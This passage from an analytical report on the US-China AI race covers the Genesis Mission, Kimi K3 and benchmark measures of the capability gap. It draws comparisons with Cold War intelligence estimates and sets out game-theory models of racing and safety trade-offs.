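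Trump ordered the White House's July 2025 action plan on 23 January, four days before the market fell, so the dates don't fit the idea that R1 caused it. He probably would have wanted a plan even without a shock from China. R1 may have influenced the plan's contents, for example the section that encourages American companies to release open-weight models, as DeepSeek had just done with great success.

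The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and, as quoted in Asia Times, promises to win it "just like we won the space race". Schmidt's commission had written that the contest was not like the space race. The fear is partly about who will set the world's technical standards and partly about electricity, since American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China's has grown fast. The plan lists more than ninety actions, including cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and power lines, exporting American AI to allies and enforcing the chip controls. It provides no funding, because only Congress can do that, and it leaves most of the building to private companies.

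### The Genesis Mission

Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, in order to win a race for "global technology dominance".

The work Trump ordered was much less like a bomb project. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, was to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and use it to train AI that could suggest hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least twenty scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show that the platform worked on one of them. None of the tasks was to reach AGI before China. Trump called for urgency but added no money, making the work "subject to available appropriations".

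The sums since then have been small. FedScoop reports $320 million announced in December 2025 and a later offer of at least $293 million to research teams. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department announced $159 million in further project awards and $96 million for early-career researchers. By then it had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" simply to mean AI. Even if none of these sums overlap, they total less than $900 million, about a fortieth of what the Manhattan Project cost in 2025 money. This leaves out the laboratories and supercomputers that the department would fund anyway, but a crash programme normally needs more than the existing budget.

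Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have pledged more than that: $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The credits are not cash, and they also introduce government scientists to the companies' products.

Politicians of both parties say that the country is in a race with China, but the House has not been willing to take money from ordinary science to compete in it. For 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Department of Energy, which would build several AI supercomputers, and proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 13 percent. The House's spending bill included nothing for the new office and gave the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the White House had requested, according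 to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Darío Gil, the director of the Genesis Mission, has been pressing Congress for more funding for months (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also had to deny reports that he was diverting research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

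### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones at a lower price. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". The label "Sputnik moment" is mainly used for DeepSeek's R1, but Liu and Widder note that after K3's release, people in Washington and Silicon Valley again asked who was winning.

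Washington had no obvious response to K3. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes three decisions facing officials: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to use American AI. Each involved a trade-off. A ban on Chinese models, for instance, would protect American companies at home but would not stop customers abroad from choosing the cheaper product. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, by contrast, Truman had one large proposal to consider and approved it within five months.

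Despite the alarm, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 to discuss AI security and planned to continue the talks in Shenzhen in November. Nothing links the meetings to K3 in particular. On the eve of the Washington meeting, Rapley (2026) wrote in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that he expected little from it. He thought Xi would tell the Americans to slow down their own AI if it frightened them, while China continued developing its own.

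### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China's government clearly wants to lead in AI, but there is dispute over whether it is trying to build superintelligence before the United States to gain a decisive advantage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of this, and that American technology companies and people close to them did the most to spread the claim. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, calls the idea of a single AI race a myth.

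The membership of the two commissions fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, as does a statement by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Rendall and colleagues quote him calling in August 2026 for steps to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Liu and Widder describe how such talk can sustain itself when politicians cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, which other people then cite as proof of the race. This doesn't show that the story is false, since a chip company gains from fear of China whether or not the fear is reasonable. Chinese military writers were also warning of an AI arms race by 2017, so talk of racing is not purely American. The criticism is stronger when applied to the specific claim about superintelligence, which American writers have made far more often than Chinese officials.

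Chinese policy documents mostly concern the use of AI. The 2017 plan describes in great detail how it should be used in courts, traffic, pollution monitoring and police work. In August 2025 the State Council issued the "AI Plus" guidelines, which aim for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the competition within a few years would probably care less about how widely existing AI was used. Rapley compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon.

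According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete on things other than raw capability both because of Beijing's priorities and because the industry is constrained. If the main reason is that Beijing prefers useful AI to superintelligence, that preference may last. But if Chinese companies concentrate on cheap, practical models mainly because they cannot get enough advanced chips, they might pursue raw capability as OpenAI does once they can get them. Their record so far is compatible with both explanations.

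Some evidence does suggest Chinese interest in AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said in interviews that AGI is his company's goal. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to "general AI". The Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose models such as chatbots, so the instruction may not have been about AGI. The 2017 plan does refer to a "first-mover advantage", but in AI as a whole rather than AGI specifically.

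China's armed forces are more openly competitive. Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the military's science and technology commission, as saying "if you don't disrupt, you will be disrupted". The military wants "intelligentization", its word for building AI into command, weapons and intelligence work, and its procurement requests from recent years point to broad and hurried experiments. This is good evidence of an arms race in military AI. It is little evidence of a race to superintelligence, because a military can buy software for drones and targeting without believing that AI will soon be smarter than people.

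Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right about the Chinese government as far as its published plans go. They contain no equivalent of the American commission's proposal for a state programme to reach AGI first. But this is weak evidence, because such a programme could be secret, as the Manhattan Project was, and some of China's most capable companies say they are trying to build AGI. If Beijing decided to start a programme, it could build on its existing national laboratories, which include private companies, and its policy of passing civilian technology to the army.

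### States or companies

AI companies, unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, pay for most of their own work. Axios puts their planned spending on data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars, several hundred times the Genesis Mission's awards. Even the $32 billion a year that Schmidt's commission requested would have been small by comparison. Including military contracts and subsidies for chip factories would narrow the gap but would not make the state the main investor. China's government plays a larger part in its economy, but the 2017 plan also relied on companies and private capital.

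AI companies' history suggests that they are spending the money mostly because they fear each other, rather than China. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to be the first to build AGI. Szilárd made the same argument about Germany and the atomic bomb in 1939. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", although no Chinese company had a comparable product at the time. The shocks that did come from China were also largely commercial. Investors sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 because efficient models might need fewer chips. Axios describes K3 as a threat to American companies' prices and valuations, and to the case for building ever larger data centres.

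Commercial rivalry explains most of the speed of AI development. If China had no AI industry, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be trying to beat one another to the next model, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself make them stop.

Government's role is harder to measure, because much of it consists of removing obstacles. The 2025 plan offers companies faster permits, more electricity and fewer rules. If power and permits limit data centre construction, this could matter more than any research grant. Fear of China also gives companies another argument against regulation. Spending figures probably understate the influence of that fear, because budgets don't record the safety laws that Congress decided not to pass.

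## Who is ahead: past mistakes and the claim that China may lead

Early in the nuclear age, American intelligence first underestimated the Soviet Union and then overestimated it. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought a Soviet atomic bomb was probably four years away, when it was only weeks away. Less than ten years later the agency expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but the Soviets built only a handful.

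### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In July 1948 the director of the CIA told Truman it was remotely possible that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most likely date. American analysts gave the same two dates in July 1949. They repeated them in a CIA memorandum dated 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test, apparently because they had not heard that other officials were already studying the fallout.

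The analysts had no spy inside the Soviet project, so they worked from what they knew about uranium. Groves had spent the war buying up the world's best ore, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and he believed the Soviet Union had very little of its own. Western intelligence also learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld in East Germany was making very pure calcium, which the Soviets used to produce uranium metal. The analysts used clues like this to estimate how much metal Soviet reactors would have, and so how soon the reactors could make enough plutonium for a bomb.

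Some American officials underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. Soviet specialists had found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, which Kurchatov thought saved him about a year, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia soon provided more. Spies had also given him the design of the American plutonium bomb. Bush and Conant, who ran American wartime research, had made a better guess with less information. In September 1944 they warned that any country with good scientists and enough industry could catch up in three or four years, while Groves thought it might take twenty.

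A late predicted date for the first Soviet bomb suited several people. Truman was holding the defence budget below $15 billion a year and counted on the atomic monopoly to offset the much larger Soviet army. Groves could take the date as proof that his ore purchases and secrecy had worked. The analysts seem to have reached their estimate honestly, but nobody in power had much reason to question it.

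Physical evidence corrected the mistake. Strauss had pressed in 1947 for a system to detect foreign tests, and the air force began flying aircraft fitted with paper filters. On 3 September 1949 one aircraft picked up radioactive dust between Japan and Alaska. An atomic explosion produces substances that decay at different known rates, so chemists could date the blast from the proportions that remained. A panel under Bush confirmed on 19 September that the blast had been a bomb, and Truman told the public four days later.

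### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, a rocket that could reach the United States, and in October it used another R-7 to launch Sputnik. In 1958 the CIA and the intelligence branches of the armed forces jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961 they estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers in place. The true number was about four, and the United States by then had several dozen.

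American radar in Turkey could follow Soviet test flights, and U-2 spy planes had photographed the test range. But the U-2 flights covered only part of the Soviet Union and ended after the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960. The analysts could not find any deployed missiles to count, so they estimated how many the factories could produce if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave them top priority. Khrushchev encouraged such estimates by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. In fact, he had decided to deploy very few R-7s and wait for a better model, because each R-7 needed a huge launch site and many hours of preparation.

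Khrushchev gained most from the error, since it made him look strong without the expense of building more missiles. In the United States, air force intelligence produced the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and the air force stood to run the new American land-based missiles. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, produced the lowest estimates. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former air force secretary, accused Eisenhower of complacency, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he could not explain why without discussing the spy planes.

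The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in August 1960 and photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. A year of such pictures showed almost no missiles where analysts had expected them, though the air force still insisted there were about 50. By then Kennedy was president and had asked Congress for more missiles. The buildup prompted by the mistaken estimates continued after the error was exposed, and his administration later settled on a force of 1,000 Minutemen.

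Before they had evidence from air filters and satellites, analysts judged Soviet weapons progress by the country's resources. In 1949 they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb too late because they thought the country was short of uranium. In 1958 they overestimated how many missiles it would have because they knew it had big factories. Judging Chinese AI by China's shortage of chips or its abundance of electricity could lead to the same mistakes.

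### Measuring the gap in months

Analysts of AI can at least test the rival's products, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and an American laboratory can run them on its own computers. Testers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as fixing software bugs, and combine the results from many of them into a single score.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, measures the gap between American and Chinese models with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model from benchmark results, on a scale that puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The gap is the number of months between the date an American model first reached a given score and the date a Chinese model did. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese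 models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Epoch AI more recently estimated the gap at four months since January 2026, but it compared open-weight models with closed ones. A few American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

The US government has its own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company's new open-weight model, and found it about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

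p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then stretches the scale so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 has about twelve times the odds of solving a given task, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 scored closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

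The gap is much smaller in DeepSeek's own technical report. On the benchmarks that the company chose to publish, V4 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI committed to a list of tests before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But one of those tests, PortBench, is CAISI's own and is secret. It requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, and DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent against 60 for Opus 4.6. The two were close on a well-known public test of software repair, where V4 scored 74 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 79.

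Keeping PortBench secret helps prevent companies from training models on it, deliberately or by accident, and so inflating their scores. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is fair. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and points to an index by Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant while CAISI's was widening. CAISI's parent department also runs the export controls on chips, and a widening gap would make those controls look effective.

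The suspicion is reasonable, but other evidence mostly supports CAISI. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit with no stake in export controls, wrote the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 scored 46 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent. A fairer complaint is that abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the total, and those puzzles were the only test of it that V4 took.

The next result was better for China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December. The assessment did not include a test of abstract reasoning this time, so part of the improvement since DeepSeek V4 may come from the change of tests.

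British testers reached similar figures for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares models on 70 tasks that range from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 matched a model five months older. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. But it warns that two closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, brought some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, which open models had not yet matched.

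### The tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three rival models were less than two months old. Taken at face value, these results would put China almost level with the United States.

A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of K3's hacking skills. They asked K3 to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, better than GLM-5.2's 24. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76.2 percent. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of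 its choice on the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, while K3's safeguards did not block any attacks. A criminal would therefore find a smaller difference between the models than the testers did. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is also less certain than the others because it is based on a single benchmark.

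Moonshot's choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), found that 24 of the 35 benchmarks covered vision or work as an agent. None covered hacking, biology or long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. On Epoch's hard mathematics test, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, but K3's results in mathematics and hacking fit his suspicion.

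How far K3 trails the best American models also depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 puts K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's broader index, where K3's score is an estimate, the gap is 4.4 to 5.3 months. K3 seems to have been nearly level with the best American models at everyday programming, but five months or more behind in mathematics and hacking.

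### Why percentages tell a different story

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then by 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported another record low of around 3 percent.

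These figures can be correct even if China is many months behind. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 44 | 78 | 34 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 71 | 39 |

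An index made from the mathematics and science tests would put China 3 points behind, while one made from the programming and hacking tests would put it more than 36 points behind. Both would compare the same two models, with the same eight-month gap. The difference is smaller on easy tests because both models score close to full marks. By CAISI's formula, if DeepSeek V4 solves 90% of a set of tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve about 99%, a lead of only 9 points. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the same difference in ability gives a lead of 43 points. A percentage gap can therefore shrink just because the tests have become too easy.

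Percentages mislead even more on a scale like Epoch's, where zero has no particular meaning. On that index, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores about 159. GPT-4's score is only 21 percent lower, which greatly understates the difference that anyone who has used both models would notice.

Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because the result depends on how fast the leader is improving. The open-weight models in Epoch's comparison were 8 index points behind. By scaling01's calculation, OpenAI has been gaining about 14 points a year and Anthropic about 25. Eight points is therefore nearly seven months of progress at OpenAI's pace but less than four at Anthropic's. If the leaders speed up and the followers stay the same number of points behind, the gap in months shrinks.

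### Unreleased models and forecasts

All these comparisons use the date a company releases a model. Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April and gave access, at first, only to selected partners. In July scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back even stronger models, including GPT-6, because they did not know what the law would allow. OpenAI released a GPT-6 model later that year. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. The American lead could therefore be larger or smaller than published scores indicate, though the known cases suggest it is larger.

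China may need longer to match today's best American model than its current lag suggests. K3 had reached a level that American models passed about five months earlier, but scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until about March 2027, 11 months after that model was announced. The projection extends past trends, so a sudden Chinese advance would make it wrong.

Reports from the end of 2026 disagree about which way the gap is moving. Seven weeks after China Daily published its 3 percent figure, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another's outputs) might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Both reports could be right, since Ahmed's is a forecast and China Daily was describing current scores.

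On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the size of the gap matters less than its causes. They divide Chinese ability into what comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and what comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If a large part comes from the United States, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did, and an American pause to work on safety would reduce the lead by less than the figures suggest. Nobody has measured the two shares, and benchmark scores cannot separate them, but their sizes still matter to anyone deciding whether America can slow down without losing too much of its lead.

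By late 2026, the tests suggested that released American models led Chinese ones by roughly four to eight months in general ability. The gap between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs was much longer, at four years, but AI changes much more in six months than bombs did.

### The case that China leads, or will

People who say China is ahead usually mean in something other than having the best model. According to an essay in *American Affairs*, Americans too rarely measure themselves by the categories the Chinese emphasise, such as the spread of open models and practical applications. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a related point to a House committee in April 2026. His *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) describes a Chinese effort to build every layer of the technology, from chips to applications.

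China's clearest advantage is electricity. The country generates more than twice as much as the United States, where companies often wait years to connect a data centre to the grid. China also accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing, against about 16 percent for the United States, and in 2024 its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Developers of AI that controls machines need machines to train it on and cheap parts to build them, and China has both. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that this productive capacity, combined with a protected home market, lets Chinese companies cut costs and pay for research on a scale that no single Western country can match. Rhodium thinks the United States could keep its edge only by pooling demand and production with its allies.

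China's universities award more doctorates in science and engineering than American universities. This matters most if the graduates stay, but many of the best AI researchers trained in China have gone to work in the United States. Some have since returned, and companies like DeepSeek have built strong models with mostly home-trained staff.

China leads in open-weight models. The best ones of 2026 were Chinese, and they are cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. The American coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one. However, capable Chinese models don't always attract many users. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it was the most capable Chinese model yet, but in its first month it was downloaded less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's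 open-weight gpt-oss had been in its own first month.

Some forecasters expect China to take the lead in models too. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, predicted that a Chinese model would come first on a major leaderboard. Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but not first place when the report's forecast page was last updated. They have come first on narrower rankings, GLM-5.2 in one for coding agents and K3 in one for web design. The trends that scaling01 calculated would put China ahead on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on Epoch's, so the forecast depends too much on the choice of index to be very useful.

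### Chips and capital

A shortage of advanced chips is the main reason to doubt a Chinese lead. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, took about 4 trillion trillion, less than a hundredth as many. The figure for Grok is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in computing power between the two models.

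The two models nevertheless score almost the same on Epoch's index, 147.4 for Grok 4 and 146.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A follower can evidently reach last year's level with much less computing power than the leader needed, because it knows which methods work and can sometimes learn from the leader's outputs. An analyst who counted only chips would have placed DeepSeek much further behind, just as analysts who counted uranium placed the Soviet bomb too far in the future. This doesn't show that a country short of chips could take the lead, because a leader has nobody to follow. Chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which benchmarks do not measure.

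The United States has far more capital for AI too. Its companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, whereas Z.ai's entire revenue in 2025 was $105 million. Investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion by July 2026, so Chinese developers can raise money, but not yet on the American scale. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that China's industrial policy builds factories while holding down the value of companies. It finds a weakness on the American side as well, because so much capital depends on the expectation that AI will raise productivity. If the gains disappoint, investors could withdraw much faster than a power station or a factory wears out. CSIS also doubts that China has an advantage in spreading AI through its economy, despite its government's emphasis on doing so.

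### Which advantages would bring power

A lead in AI is useful to a government only if the government can turn it into wealth, military strength or influence. In 1957 the Soviet Union became the first country with an intercontinental missile, but the missile was too cumbersome to deploy in numbers. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for explaining how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI arrives.

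How much each advantage matters depends on how long an early lead would last. A study by the research organisation RAND contrasts the view that AGI would spread until rivals caught up with the view that the leader could use it to make its lead permanent.

If the leader can entrench itself, a few months' lead in models could outweigh everything else. In that case the United States is better placed, because it has the chips to train the strongest systems and run millions of copies of them. China's electricity would help it only to the extent that it could get chips to use the power. This could change quickly if Chinese factories learned to make enough good chips, because expanding a power grid takes much longer than filling a data centre with chips.

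If AGI spreads, China's factories and robots look more valuable. An AI system can design a better drone or battery, but a country still has to manufacture it, and China could probably do so sooner and in larger numbers, even with a model six months behind the best. In a long war, this might matter more than having the better model. American capital would still matter a good deal because it could pay for new factories, though they would take time to build.

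Open models would bring a weaker kind of power. They could help Chinese companies win customers and give China more say over technical standards, especially in countries that cannot afford American services. But Beijing could not threaten to cut off a model that another government had already downloaded, whereas Washington could order an American company to stop serving a foreign customer.

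## Models of why rivals speed up and take risks

A country that trails by six months may give up, or it may take more risks to catch up. Its choice depends on how much it would gain by winning, how much a disaster would harm it and what it expects its rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, reduces a race to these few quantities.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

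*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each develop AGI carefully or race for it. One of them is certain to get there first. Their chances are equal if both make the same choice, but a country that races against a careful rival is more likely to win. In the model, racing by either country harms both by adding to the danger of a war or an uncontrollable system.

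Suppose that coming first is worth 12 points and coming second 2, and that a country racing against a careful rival comes first 80 percent of the time. If both are careful, each can expect 7 points, the average of 12 and 2. If only one races, it can expect 10 points and its careful rival 4, less the shared loss. With a shared loss of 1 point, the results are as follows, with American points first.

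| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| US races | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose the United States gets 9 points for racing and 7 for being careful if China is careful, and 6 for racing and 3 for being careful if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 6 points each, when they could have had 7 each by being careful. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, people assume a game of this kind when they argue that if we don't build AGI, someone worse will.

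Now suppose that racing is more dangerous, with a shared cost of 5.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | 7, 7 | −1, 5 |
| US races | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |

Racing against a careful China now earns the United States only 5 points, so it would rather be careful too. If China races, the United States should still race, because 2 points is better than −1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could catch a hare alone. The outcomes where both countries are careful and where both race are stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone.

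In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on trust. Racing raises the American chance of winning by 30 percentage points whatever China does, and winning is worth 10 points more than losing, so racing gains 3 points. But it also brings on the shared cost of 5 if China would have been careful. The United States should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is above 3/5, or 60 percent. When the shared cost is only 1, even complete trust is not enough. Abraham and colleagues write the condition for a prisoner's dilemma as

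(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

where A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is a careful country's chance of beating a racer, and c is the shared cost.

A country's beliefs about its rival can make it race even if its own leaders see a stag hunt. Suppose American leaders put the cost at 5 but think Chinese leaders put it at 1. They will expect China to race whatever they do, so they will race too. The dispute over the hydrogen bomb was partly about such beliefs, since Fermi and Rabi had some trust in a mutual pledge not to develop it and Sakharov had none.

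Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to race permanently if the other breaks its word. This threat can keep both careful if they do better in the meantime by both being careful than by both racing, and if AGI still looks far off. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats and wins faces no later rounds in which it could be punished. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could make cooperation possible.

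### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, modelled arms races without assuming that anyone calculates. He thought his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. With x and y as the two countries' levels of armament, they are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The left side of each equation is how fast a country adds weapons. In the first, *k* measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's weapons, *a* measures how much the burden of its own weapons holds it back, and *g* measures the grievances or ambitions that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. In the second, *l*, *b* and *h* measure the same things for the rival.

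The race settles if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. For example, let a and b be 2, k and l be 1, and g and h be 10. Both countries stop at 10 units, where the reaction (10) and the grievance (10) balance the burden (20). If instead a and b are 1 and k and l are 2, the race grows without limit. Starting from 10 units each, the countries each have about 44 after one year, 138 after two and 392 after three.

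Richardson got a good fit to European military budgets before 1914, though he had only a few years of data. His equation fits the nuclear build-up badly. When the American stockpile peaked in 1967, dx/dt was zero. The Soviet stockpile was still growing, which made ky larger every year. If k, a and g were fixed, the American stockpile should have started growing again at once, but it shrank. Researchers who fitted such equations to American and Soviet military budgets also found only weak and inconsistent signs that either country's spending followed the other's.

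One reason is that governments respond to what they believe their rival has, as the missile gap showed. Another is that the Soviet arsenal was only one of several causes of the American build-up. A modeller can include the other causes in g, but a large enough g would fit almost any arsenal.

It is also unclear whether arms races lead to war. Richardson found that rapid arming and war tend to go together. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites later work that found the same pattern in most arms races but not in nuclear build-ups. It also argues that a race for a new technology needs a different model, because developing the technology may itself cause a disaster.

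### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races builds on. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

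With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice follows in a few steps. Call its lead Δ and its safety level s. The laggard can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and it then succeeds safely with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will leave the leader alone as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader has no reason to be less careful than this, since it wins anyway. If it is more careful, the laggard will overtake it. Its safety level is therefore min(1, Δ/e), which matches the paper's result.

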